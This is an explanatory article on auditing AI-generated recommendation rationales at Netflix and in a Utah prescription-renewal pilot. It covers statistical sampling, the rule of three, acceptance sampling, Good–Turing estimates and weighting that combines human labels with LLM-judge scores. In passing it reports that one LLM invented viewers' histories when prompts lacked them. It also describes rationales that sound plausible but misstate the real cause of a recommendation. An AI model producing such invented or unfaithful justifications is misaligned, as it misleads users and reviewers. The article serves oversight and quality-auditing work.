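# Reviewing AI-generated recommendation rationales by sample

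## What a recommendation rationale is and how review by sample works

A recommendation rationale is the text that an AI system gives as its reason for a recommendation. A streaming service may show one under a film, and a medical program may attach one to its advice about a drug. Recommender systems used to fill in fixed templates, so designers could in effect check every sentence by checking the template. Large language models (LLMs) write each text anew. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain that free text at Netflix lacks the guaranteed correctness of templates, so someone has to measure how correct it is, but people cannot read hundreds of thousands of new texts a week. Such operators use software to score every rationale and have people review a small sample at regular intervals.

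The Netflix rationales compare a film to one the viewer has already watched. One describes a holiday romance as "about love and new beginnings, much like *My Secret Santa*". A clinical example comes from Utah, where the company Doctronic is piloting an AI that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists eight checks that come before a renewal, including the condition the drug treats, whether it works, side effects, interactions and recent laboratory tests. A rationale based on those checks might read, "Renew this tablet for 90 days because the patient takes it for high blood pressure, reports steady readings and no side effects, and takes nothing that interacts with it."

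Both texts contain three claims. The first describes the item (a holiday romance, a drug for high blood pressure), and the second describes the person (a viewer who enjoyed *My Secret Santa*, a patient with steady readings). The third, expressed by a written or implied "because", is that these facts led the system to its recommendation. Each claim can be false while the other two are true.

### Three ways a rationale can be bad

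In *Beyond Factual Correctness*, Wang (2026) defines a rationale as misstating the item if it mentions at least one feature the item lacks, as when it attributes a Nolan film to Spielberg. To notice this, a reviewer needs the item's record: director, cast, genre and synopsis for a film, or uses, doses and interactions for a drug. Software can do part of the comparison. *HELM* (2026), an evaluation framework for LLM-based recommenders, includes an automatic check of claimed attributes against the item's metadata. Looser claims are harder to check this way. Reviewers at Netflix repeatedly found weak comparisons between stand-up specials that shared surface tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and a reviewer has to know something about both specials to spot the problem.

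A rationale can be true of the item but wrong about the person, and checking it against the item's record won't reveal the error. Wang imagines a viewer who has always picked warm, light-hearted films and is now recommended a prison drama with themes of hope and redemption. The film may be a reasonable suggestion, but the rationale praises its realistic depiction of suffering, which is accurate but is also what this viewer has avoided. In Wang's notation, H is the set of features that the user's history supports, g(f) is how much the user values a feature f, and τ is a threshold. The rationale misstates the user's preferences if it promotes some f that is outside H and for which g(f) < τ. Nobody can observe g, so Wang estimates it from the user's past choices. A reviewer has to do the same, and so needs to see the viewing history. At Netflix, a generator writes rationales for each film and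 a separate model then matches them to viewers, so the same text can suit one viewer and be wrong for another. A reviewer checking for this fault therefore has to see the rationale paired with a particular viewer.

In medicine, the equivalent error is a rationale that misdescribes the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a pharmacy fill record, which lists the drugs dispensed, with a full health record. Only the full record is likely to show falling kidney function, a new diagnosis, or a note that a doctor stopped a drug at a recent visit although the prescription still looks active. If a doctor has stopped the drug, a reviewer with only the fill record would pass the false claim that the patient is still taking it as prescribed. The Office recommended encouraging access to the full record but not requiring it, so reviewers may lack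 the facts they need to catch the error for some patients. According to the National Law Review, US Food and Drug Administration guidance from January 2026 recommends that decision-support software show clinicians patient-specific information, including what is unknown, so that they can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

The remaining fault, which is harder to see, is that a rationale can be accurate about the item and the person and still not be the reason the system acted on. *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2024) describes LLM rationales as justifications of why a recommendation might make sense to the user, rather than analyses of the algorithm's internal mechanics. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) notes the same criticism of any rationale that a system produces after the fact. *LLMs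 Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026), a position paper on how LLMs account for human decisions, argues that if one program gets the choice right and another writes a persuasive account of it, the pair will pass any test that rewards plausible prose. The same argument applies to recommendation rationales.

An experiment on the recommender does expose this fault. The reviewer removes the supposed reason, runs the system again and checks whether the recommendation changes. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) works through a case with an invented user profile in which *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart*. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's past films reverses the order. Other science fiction in the profile, such as *Apollo 13*, matters much less. So a rationale for *Alien* that said "because you liked *Apollo 13*" would sound fine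 but be largely untrue.

In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested removals of this kind on MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of film ratings. They used seven search methods to find past films whose removal would push a user's top recommendation out of the top five. Depending on the method, the removed set averaged about 10 to 21 films, and removing one or two films was enough in only 0 to 7% of the successful cases. The study covers only one recommender, and the methods may have missed smaller sets that would also have worked, but the results suggest that a rationale naming one earlier film will rarely give the whole cause.

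A reviewer therefore cannot catch this fault by careful reading alone, and needs the result of such a rerun or some other trace of the model's internal evidence. *FIRE* (2025), a method for generating faithful explanations, includes such evidence in its definition of a good explanation.

The review guidelines determine which of these faults are counted. A rationale counts as bad if it fails at least one condition in the guidelines. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) applies the same rule to the recommender RecGPT, where a result qualifies only if it passes every criterion. If no condition requires a rationale to give the real cause of the recommendation, reviewers will pass rationales that give a false one, and the measured quality will be higher as a result.

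### Scattered errors and systematic failures

Some bad rationales have unrelated faults, such as a wrong release year in one and a muddled plot description in another. A systematic failure is a fault that recurs in one kind of case because of a single cause. It usually occurs within a slice, which is a group of outputs that share a feature, such as a genre, a user group or a drug class.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had an LLM explain film recommendations under 18 prompts, which varied in what they disclosed about the user and the recommender, and then read ten explanations per prompt. Whenever the prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. When the prompt included the user's real viewing history, the model used it, but it did not use the history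 when the prompt also described how the recommender had chosen the film. Two other models, one larger and one smaller, behaved the same way.

The slice in these cases is defined by a detail of the prompt, so a reviewer who sees only the finished text cannot sort by it. To recognise such failures, an operator has to store the model's inputs with each rationale.

### The running example: 100,000 rationales, 300 reviewed

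Suppose a service produces 100,000 rationales a week and people review a random sample of 300, or 0.3%. Suppose also that 1,000 of the week's rationales are for stand-up comedy and that half of those are bad. These 500 bad rationales add half a percentage point to the failure rate, the share of the week's rationales that are bad. The sample will contain on average three stand-up rationales, including one or two bad ones. If the same 500 errors were spread across the whole catalogue, the failure rate would be identical and the sample would still contain one or two of them on average. But when the errors are all in stand-up, about half the rationales that people see when browsing that genre are bad, and a single repair would remove all 500.

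Reading every text would settle the matter, but it would take many hours. Operators often want three reviewers per text so that a majority can decide, which means 300,000 readings for 100,000 texts a week. Published reading speeds differ widely. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators each labelled the same 1,952 factual claims, with up to ten web pages to inspect per claim. This took 294 person-hours in total, or about three minutes per reading. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of correct and incorrect claims, reports that people reviewed roughly 350 claims an hour.

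| Reading speed | All 100,000, three reviewers each | 300, three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes per reading | 15,000 hours (375 people at 40 hours a week) | 45 hours |
| 350 readings an hour | about 860 hours (21 people) | about 2.6 hours |

Reviewers with the film's record beside the rationale probably work at a speed between these. Checking a prescription rationale could well take longer than three minutes if the reviewer has to consult a health record. Both kinds of rationale often contain several claims.

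### One week of review

The week's review starts with a list of every text the system produced, since a text missing from the list can't be reviewed. The operator has to decide what counts as output. Netflix's pipeline sends a rejected text back to the generator for up to three revisions, then drops it if it is still rejected. Kong and colleagues sample from both the dropped and the served texts, so reviewers can see good rationales that the software dropped.

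The operator then scores all 100,000 rationales automatically, usually with an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Netflix tunes one judge for each of three conditions that every rationale must meet, and each judge returns a pass or a fail with a short reason. The operator uses these verdicts to block bad rationales before anyone sees them and to get a rough overview of the output, including the parts that no person will read.

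The operator then draws the 300 items at random, so every item has a known probability of selection, here 3 in 1,000. Three reviewers label each sampled item against the guidelines, and their majority verdict becomes the human label. Netflix's raters also write down why a text fails. These notes can later show that several failures have the same cause, which the labels alone cannot show.

Suppose an ordinary week yields about 6 bad rationales in 300, or 2%, and this week yields 13. The operator compares the count with past weeks to detect drift, a change over time in the inputs, the generator or the judge that alters quality or its measurement. Drift can occur when new titles arrive, user groups shift or someone updates a model. Because the count also varies by chance, the operator sets a trigger in advance, a rule stating which measured value starts additional review or another response.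 This week's count would set off a trigger at 12. The faulty stand-up slice would not have set it off, because it would have raised the count from the usual 6 to only 7 or 8.

Reviewers first read the 13 written reasons and find that seven concern documentaries, which make up 8% of the output, or about 24 of the 300 items. They then sample more documentary rationales to see how widespread the problem is. If the generator is at fault, the operator can withhold documentary rationales until someone has corrected the prompt. If the judge passed texts it should have rejected, it needs re-tuning. Netflix manually reviews the new version of a judge before deploying it and keeps the old one for rollback. Sometimes the guidelines are incomplete. Kong and colleagues describe texts that met every required condition but were still confusing or oddly framed. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing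 experts rewrite the guidelines for both reviewers and judges.

### Three uses of a sample

Operators want to use those 300 reviews to estimate the failure rate, look for faults that nobody has thought of, and check the LLM judge. Each purpose requires a different selection of rationales.

To estimate the failure rate, the operator has to sample items at random or correct for how they were selected. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how far off the estimate can otherwise be. The study used a sample of 3,000 machine translations from Pali that deliberately overrepresented items likely to contain errors, and a panel of LLMs found errors in 18.1% of them. Weighting each risk group by its true share of the 46,479 translations lowered the estimate to 12.2%.

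A sample meant to find new kinds of fault should cover a wide range of output. One clear instance of a new fault is enough to start an inquiry, so proportions hardly matter, and a sample that mirrors the output wastes most of its items on large, familiar categories. An operator with 30 genres could take ten rationales from each, which would give stand-up comedy ten places instead of the three it gets in a simple random draw. Netflix similarly tilts its weekly sample towards newer titles because drift is most likely to appear there. Targeted review, in which reviewers read items that already look suspicious, departs further from the output's proportions but finds mainly the kinds of fault that somebody already suspects.

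To check the judge, the operator measures its catch rate, the share of bad rationales that it marks as bad, and its false-flag rate, the share of good ones that it marks as bad. This requires many rationales of both kinds. At a failure rate of 2%, a random sample of 300 contains about six bad rationales, so one extra miss lowers the catch rate by about 17 percentage points. Netflix therefore also keeps a benchmark of human-labelled texts, about 54% of which were bad at the start of its experiments. Kong and colleagues warn that results on this benchmark are "not defect rates on live traffic".

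Reviewing only what the judge has flagged is no substitute for reviewing a random sample, because reviewers never see the bad texts it passed. It can also distort estimates of how well the judge performs. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) compared a judge of machine-written database queries with human labels using kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree fully. Kappa was 0.04 on 234 cases chosen because the judge had flagged them, and 0.42 on 200 cases drawn at random. Part of that gap probably comes from the selection, since a judge's verdicts vary less among items it has already flagged, which lowers kappa. The study reports both figures because either alone would mislead.

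A single sample can sometimes be used both to estimate a failure rate and to check the automated judge. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content-moderation system in which an LLM labels a daily probability sample to estimate how common violations are, and people relabel a random part of that sample to check the LLM. With 300 reviews a week, an operator might use 200 on a plain random sample, 60 on small or new slices and 40 on texts that the judge has flagged. If the operator selects at random within each part and records every item's probability of selection, weighting can combine the parts into one estimate of the failure rate.

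## Probability theory: what a random sample of a given size can detect

Suppose the operator uses all 300 of the week's reviews on a plain random sample, in which every rationale has the same chance of selection. Probability theory then gives the chance that the sample contains a fault of a given size, and how many weeks may pass before one appears.

### The chance of at least one bad rationale

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of reviews. A randomly drawn rationale is good with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n rationales are good with probability (1 − p)^n. The sample contains at least one bad rationale in every other case, so

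P(at least one bad) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of rationales are bad, the probability that a random sample of 300 contains no bad ones is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore about 95%.

Solving for n shows that a 99% chance of detection requires at least ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand the output of automated research, includes a similar calculation. If a quarter of audits would end in failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the same chance requires 459 reviews. The proposal therefore relies more on risk cues and less on random selection when failures are rarer.

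### The rule of three

When reviewers find nothing wrong, the operator needs to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual upper limit is the failure rate p at which a random sample of n items would contain no failures only one time in 20. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the limit is about 1%, so a service with 100,000 rationales a week could still be producing nearly 1,000 bad ones.

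*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) explains the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from keyhole operations. In the published series it examined, no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury, but the upper limit on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The paper credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and notes that it is reasonably accurate even for 20 patients, giving an upper limit of 15% when the exact figure is 14%.

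Financial auditors use the same arithmetic. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, gives an example in which an auditor can tolerate a control failing in up to 5% of cases. If the auditor finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low (3/60 is 5%). If the auditor finds two or more, that risk may be unacceptably high.

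The table gives the chance of seeing at least one bad rationale for several sample sizes and failure rates. The last column gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate when the reviewers find no bad rationales.

| Reviews (n) | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | 95% upper limit if none is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 14% | 3% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 39% | 10% | 1% | 3.0% |
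| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 78% | 26% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 63% | 10% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 0.10% |

The same percentages recur because the chance of seeing at least one bad rationale depends almost entirely on n × p, the average number of bad rationales in a sample. An average of 3 gives a 95% chance, 1 gives 63%, and 0.3 gives 26%.

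### Why the number reviewed matters more than the percentage

A service that produces ten times as many rationales doesn't need ten times as many reviews. Total output doesn't appear in the formula, though it has a small effect because reviewers never draw the same item twice, so each good rationale they remove makes the next draw slightly more likely to be bad. By an exact calculation for a failure rate of 1%, the chance that 300 reviews will find at least one bad rationale is 97% if the service produced 1,000 texts, 95.1% if it produced 100,000, and still 95.1% if it produced 10 million.

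A fixed percentage gives much more uneven results. Reviewing 0.3% of 1,000 texts means reading three, with a 3% chance of finding a bad one. Reviewing 0.3% of 10 million means reading 30,000, a hundred times the number needed for a 95% chance. The PCAOB lists the number of items in the population as having "virtually no effect" on sample size unless the population is very small. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated how many human-made labels a project should check. They used batches of 1,000 and found that larger batches changed the required sample sizes only slightly.

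The percentage reviewed does matter if review is supposed to stop bad items from getting out. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) works through an example in which people can review 600 cases a day and stop 85% of the bad ones they see. They stop 85% of all bad cases when the system handles up to 600 a day, but only 31% when it handles 1,644. Stopping 75% at that volume would take 1,451 reviews a day. By this measure, 300 reviews among 100,000 rationales are nearly worthless, since they remove at most 0.3% of the bad ones on average. They can reveal a fault that someone then fixes at its source, but the automated judge has to filter out the individual bad rationales.

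### Detecting a systematic failure

For a systematic failure, p is the slice's share of all rationales multiplied by the failure rate inside the slice. For stand-up comedy in the running example, that is 1% × 50%, or 0.5%. A sample of 300 then has a 78% chance of containing at least one bad stand-up rationale. If holiday romances make up 2% of the output and half of their rationales are bad, p is 1% and the chance of catching at least one is 95%.

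Reviewers need to see several failures of the same kind before they can suspect a common cause. If the service also has its usual 2% of scattered errors, the sample will contain about six of those, and a single faulty rationale for a holiday romance will look like one more. Suppose the catalogue consists of 50 slices of equal size. Three failures in the same slice is a reasonable minimum, because scattered errors alone would produce that in only about 1% of weeks, compared with about 28% for two.

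A sample is much less likely to contain at least three bad holiday romances than at least one. If p is 1% and reviewers check 300, the probability of finding none is 5%, exactly one 15% and exactly two 22%, which leaves about 58% for three or more. In about 40% of weeks, reviewers would see too few to suspect a pattern, even though the service had produced 1,000 bad holiday romances. Raising the chance of finding at least three to 95% would take about 630 reviews.

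A slice a tenth that size would have 200 rationales a week, 100 of them bad. Here p is 0.1%, and the chance of seeing at least one bad rationale in a given week is about 26%. If the fault persists, the chance of having seen at least one after w weeks is 1 − (1 − p)^(300w), which reaches 45% after two weeks, 78% after five and 95% after ten. Reaching a 95% chance of three sightings takes 21 weeks, by which time the service would have produced 2,100 bad rationales in that slice. Even then, reviewers will recognize a pattern only if someone keeps the written reasons from earlier weeks and compares them.

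The operator could instead review about 3,000 rationales in one week. At three minutes per reading and three reviewers per text, this would take about 450 hours. The sample has to be this large because the failing slice is small and the operator doesn't know where it is. If somebody already suspected the slice, the operator could sample from it directly. Half its rationales are bad, so reviewing five would find at least one bad rationale with 97% probability.

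Finding no failures in a small slice of the sample is also weak evidence. The drug-safety review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as age groups, with the size of the subgroup as n. A sample of 300 contains on average six rationales for holiday romances. If all six are good, the upper limit on the failure rate in that slice is 39% (the shortcut 3/n is too crude for such a small n). If a genre has ten rationales in the sample and all are good, the limit is still 26%.

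### What breaks the formula

The formula overstates the chance of finding a fault when the operator draws near-duplicates together. Suppose the system writes many similar rationales for each film, and a fault affects every rationale for 1% of the films. To save time, the operator picks 60 films at random and has people review five rationales for each. The 300 reviews then amount to only 60 independent draws, because the other four texts for a film have the fault only if the first one does. This lowers the chance of finding the fault from 95% to 45%. If the operator had drawn 300 texts individually from the full list, the chance would have stayed at 95% despite the similarity between texts, since each draw would still have had a 1% chance of being faulty.

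Klie and colleagues recommend choosing a sampling unit large enough that errors in different units are independent. For example, in a dataset of names marked in sentences, they sample whole sentences and count a sentence as wrong if any name in it is wrong. For film recommendations, the unit might be a film together with all its rationales.

In the formula, p can also be either the share of rationales that are bad or the share of views that go to bad rationales. At Netflix many users can see the same rationale, so these two shares can be very different. Suppose a service's 100,000 rationales receive 10 million views a week, and one bad rationale for a hit film gets 500,000 of those views. That rationale accounts for 5% of all views, but a random sample of 300 rationales has only a 0.3% chance of including it. A random sample of 300 views would almost certainly include it, probably about 15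 times.

Sampling views has the opposite weakness. If holiday romances make up 2% of texts but only 0.1% of views out of season, the chance of catching the fault in that slice drops from 95% to 14%. Texts that the judge blocked have no views, so they can never appear in the sample. Sampling texts suits an operator who wants to find faults in the generator, though sampling views better reflects what users experience. Kong and colleagues describe a weekly sample of about 300 texts. It favours newer titles, so the formula is only approximate for Netflix.

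Rationales missing from the list are a worse problem. If a backup text generator takes over during outages and nobody logs its output, reviewers won't find its rationales no matter how many they sample from the list. PCAOB notes that an auditor can't find omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones. The remedy is to sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. A streaming service could sample from the record of what its app displayed and check that each sampled rationale is also on the review list.

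### Acceptance sampling: passing or rejecting a whole batch

An operator can use acceptance sampling to decide whether a batch is good enough to release. People inspect n items from the batch, and the operator accepts the whole batch if they find no more than c failures and otherwise rejects it. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, Dodge and Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets during the Second World War. Testing destroyed the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but testing none risked malfunctions in battle.

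To choose n and c, the operator sets an acceptable failure rate and a higher, unacceptable one. The operator also limits two risks: rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate (the producer's risk) and accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate (the consumer's risk). Software then tries c = 0, c = 1 and so on until it finds a sample size that keeps both risks within their limits.

The trigger in the running example, 12 failures in 300 reviews, amounts to a plan with n = 300 and c = 11. A batch with a 2% failure rate would fail this test about 2% of the time, and a batch with a 5% failure rate would pass it about 18% of the time. If the faulty holiday romances raise the overall rate from 2% to 3%, the batch fails in only about 19% of weeks, even though the sample contains at least one of the bad romances in 95% of weeks. The test uses only the total number of failures, so people still have to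 read the reasons for failure in batches that pass.

Some plans allow inspectors to stop early. In double sampling, they inspect a smaller sample first and take a second only if the result is unclear. In sequential sampling, they decide after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue inspecting. Klie and colleagues recommend capping a sequential plan at the size of the equivalent single sample, because otherwise inspectors could go through the whole batch if the result stayed unclear.

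In one set of calculations, acceptance sampling reduced the number of reviews by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate by a confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated samples. The calculations assumed batches of 1,000 and were not tested on a real annotation project. The largest savings came from capped sequential plans, which work well only when the true failure rate is clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. When it lies between the rates set as acceptable and unacceptable, inspectors may have to keep reviewing until they reach the cap. Acceptance sampling also gives the operator only a verdict on the batch, so someone who has to report a failure rate or follow it over time still needs an estimate.

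Klie and colleagues also simulated the plans on two datasets with known errors: CoNLL 2003, where 6.4% of sentences contain a wrong label, and the film-review dataset IMDB, where 2.0% of labels are wrong. Under their strict standard, an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 3% is unacceptable. Their relaxed standard uses 2% and 5%. The table shows the average number of items inspected.

| Dataset and standard | Confidence interval | Single sample | Capped sequential plan |
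|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |

CoNLL 2003's error rate is so far above both limits that a sequential plan rejects it quickly, with well over 50% fewer reviews. On IMDB under the relaxed standard, a single sample needs more reviews than the confidence interval does. The confidence-interval column also shows a favourable case, because it assumes the planner expected the acceptable error rate. A planner who expected the unacceptable rate would have needed between 443 and 1,993 reviews.

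Stopping early also lowers the chance of finding new faults in rationales, which is another purpose of the same reviews. An operator who stopped after 155 reviews would have a 79% chance of seeing at least one of the bad holiday romances, compared with 95% after 300. Early stopping therefore makes more sense for a quick release decision than for the weekly review.

### How much failure lies in types not yet seen

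The calculations so far start from a fault of a known size. Reviewers may also want to know how much they are missing altogether, which they can estimate from the sample itself using the Good–Turing method. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician Good published the method in 1953, based on his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where Allied codebreakers had to estimate the probabilities of items they had rarely or never seen.

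The Good-Turing estimator estimates the share of a population that belongs to types that don't appear in the sample. In its simplest form, it is the number of types that occur exactly once in the sample divided by the number of items in the sample (Skorski, 2021, *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*).

This works because an item whose type occurs only once in the sample would have been new if it had been drawn after all the others. The share of such items therefore estimates how often one more draw would bring a new type. If type s makes up a share p_s of the population, the estimate from a sample of n items averages Σ p_s(1 − p_s)^(n−1). The true unseen share averages Σ p_s(1 − p_s)^n, which is almost the same when n is large.

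Suppose that ten weeks of review, or 3,000 rationales, turn up 60 bad ones, and reviewers sort them by cause:

| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Weak comparison between two titles | 23 |
| Wrong plot detail | 16 |
| Wrong cast or year | 9 |
| Spoiler | 4 |
| Invented viewing history | 2 |
| Six other types, once each | 6 |

Six types occur exactly once, so an estimated 6/60, or about 10%, of bad rationales belong to types that reviewers have never seen. At a failure rate of 2%, the service produces about 2,000 bad rationales a week, and about 200 of them would be of unseen types.

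The estimate is rough. Skorski shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.608/n. With the worst possible mix of types, the typical error for 60 failures would be 10 percentage points, as large as the estimate itself. Skorski's more detailed formula, applied to the counts in the table, gives a typical error of about 4.5 points, so a reasonable range is 100 to 300 unseen failures a week.

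The estimate doesn't show whether those 200 bad rationales have one cause or 50. By the detection formula, if a single type of failure made up 0.1% of all rationales, or 100 a week, 3,000 reviews would have had a 95% chance of including at least one example. The unseen failures are therefore probably spread over several types, each producing fewer than 100 bad rationales a week.

The estimate also depends heavily on how finely reviewers divide the types. If they split the 23 weak comparisons by genre, and nine genres had one comparison each, the count of types seen once would rise from 6 to 15 and the estimate from 10% to 25%. If they merged everything into two types, "factual error" and "unsuitable text", the estimate would fall to zero.

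*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The paper measures the share of situations with too few examples in the data. That share rose as the definition of a situation became finer, from activity alone (14 types), to activity and sensor tilt (44 types), to activity, tilt and intensity of movement (78 types). For rationales, a sensible rule is to put two failures in the same type if one repair would fix both. The operator should settle this before counting, because otherwise the estimate can come out at almost any value.

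*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same count to the text a model learns from. It shows that, for arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, a model's error rate after initial training should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound doesn't apply directly to a rationale generator, which usually has the film's record in front of it and has gone through further training. But it does give operators a reason to look for unseen faults among obscure titles, where the generator has learned the least that could make up for a thin record.

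### Imperfect reviewers and a changing process

All these figures hold only if reviewers mark every bad rationale they read as bad. If they catch only a fraction k of them, the chance of at least one detection becomes 1 − (1 − kp)^n. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this reasoning to plan how many records of AI agents' work people should read. At a violation rate of 5%, reviewers who miss nothing need to read 59 records for a 95% chance of finding a violation, while reviewers who miss half need to read 119. Missing half also lowers the chance of noticing at least one bad holiday romance in 300 reviews from 95% to 78%.

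The operator can also use the rule of three to check the reviewers, by planting rationales known to be bad. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* calculates that catching all 29 of 29 planted cases shows a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, and that showing a rate of at least 95% requires catching 59 of 59. These results hold only for faults like the planted ones. If reviewers can't recognise a fault, such as a plausible rationale that gives a false cause for the recommendation, k is zero and even reviewing every text wouldn't find it.

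Reviewers may also flag good rationales by mistake. If they do this for 1% of good rationales, a sample of 300 will contain about three false alarms even when every rationale is good, so finding at least one flag is weak evidence of a real problem. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* avoids this by assuming that a second check removes every false alarm.

The theory also assumes a stable process. In the ten-week calculation, the fault is present from the first week. If it began in week eight, only 900 of the 3,000 reviews could include it, and the chance of seeing it at least once would be 59% instead of 95%. Ten clean weeks put the upper limit on the average failure rate over that period at 0.1%, but this limit applies to the following week only if the generator, the catalogue and the users stay much the same. After a new model or a rewritten prompt,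 the operator has to start counting again, and after a first clean week of 300 reviews the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

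## Survey statistics: choosing which rationales to review and combining the labels with automated scores

By the time people start reviewing, the judge has scored all 100,000 rationales, and even imperfect verdicts help locate the bad ones. A plain random sample doesn't use this information. Survey statisticians have long used easily collected information about a whole population to learn more from a small sample that takes more work to measure. The operator can use the judge's verdicts to choose which rationales people read, and then to help estimate the failure rate from the human labels.

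### Four ways to choose 300 rationales

Simple random selection gives every rationale the same chance of review. In stratified selection, the operator divides the output into groups (strata), such as genres or the judge's passes and flags, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. In score-weighted selection, each rationale's probability of review depends on an automated score, such as the judge's estimate of how likely the text is to be bad, or how uncertain that estimate is. Pinterest selects content for moderation review this way. Targeted review covers only specific rationales, such as the 300 with the worst scores.

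When some rationales are more likely to be selected than others, the share of bad ones in the sample is misleading. To correct for this, each reviewed rationale is weighted by the inverse of its selection probability, so one with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50. If π_i is the probability of selecting rationale i, the estimated number of bad rationales is the sum of 1/π_i over the bad ones in the sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The estimate is right on average because each bad rationale has probability π_i of entering the sample and adds 1/π_i when it does, so its expected contribution is 1. This holds however poor the judge is, as long as every rationale has some chance of selection.

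Suppose the judge flags 5,000 of the week's rationales and passes 95,000, and the operator draws 150 at random from each group. Reviewers find 90 bad rationales in the flagged sample and 3 in the passed sample. Each flagged rationale in the sample represents 5,000/150, or about 33, and each passed one represents 95,000/150, or about 633. With these weights, an estimated 3,000 of the flagged rationales and 1,900 of the passed ones are bad, for a total of 4,900 and a failure rate of 4.9%. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 93/300, or 31%.

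The same numbers also measure the judge's accuracy. It flagged 3,000 of the estimated 4,900 bad rationales, a catch rate of 61%, and 2,000 of the estimated 95,100 good ones, a false-flag rate of 2.1%. The share it flagged, 5%, is close to the true failure rate only because the 1,900 misses and the 2,000 false flags nearly cancel. A new generator or judge could change either count and make the flagged share a poor estimate of the failure rate.

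### Why targeted review alone gives no failure rate

If reviewers had read only 300 flagged rationales, they would have found about 180 bad ones. The operator could conclude that about 3,000 of the 5,000 flagged rationales are bad, but would know nothing about the 95,000 that passed. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 3%, if every passed rationale is good, to 98%, if every passed rationale is bad. Weighting can't help, because the passed rationales had a selection probability of zero.

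Epidemiologists faced this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when people with symptoms were the most likely to get a test. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) shows that better knowledge of the test's accuracy narrows the possible infection rate among people who took it, but leaves the rate among everyone else unconstrained. Narrowing that rate requires a further assumption about how strongly testing favoured infected people. For rationales, an operator might assume that passed ones are bad no more often than flagged ones. This seems safe for any useful judge, but it lowers the upper limit only from 98% to 60%. Even a small random sample of passed rationales narrows the range far more.

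### Splitting the reviews between flagged and passed rationales

The estimate of 4,900 is less certain than it looks. For each group, the standard error of the estimated count (the typical size of its sampling error) is

N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h)

where N_h is the size of the group, p_h the share of it that is bad and n_h the number reviewed. For flagged rationales this is 5,000 × √(0.6 × 0.4/150), or 200. For passed ones it is 95,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98/150), or about 1,090. The two errors are independent, so the operator adds their squares and takes the root, which gives about 1,100 for the total. An approximate 95% interval runs from 2,700 to 7,100 bad rationales.

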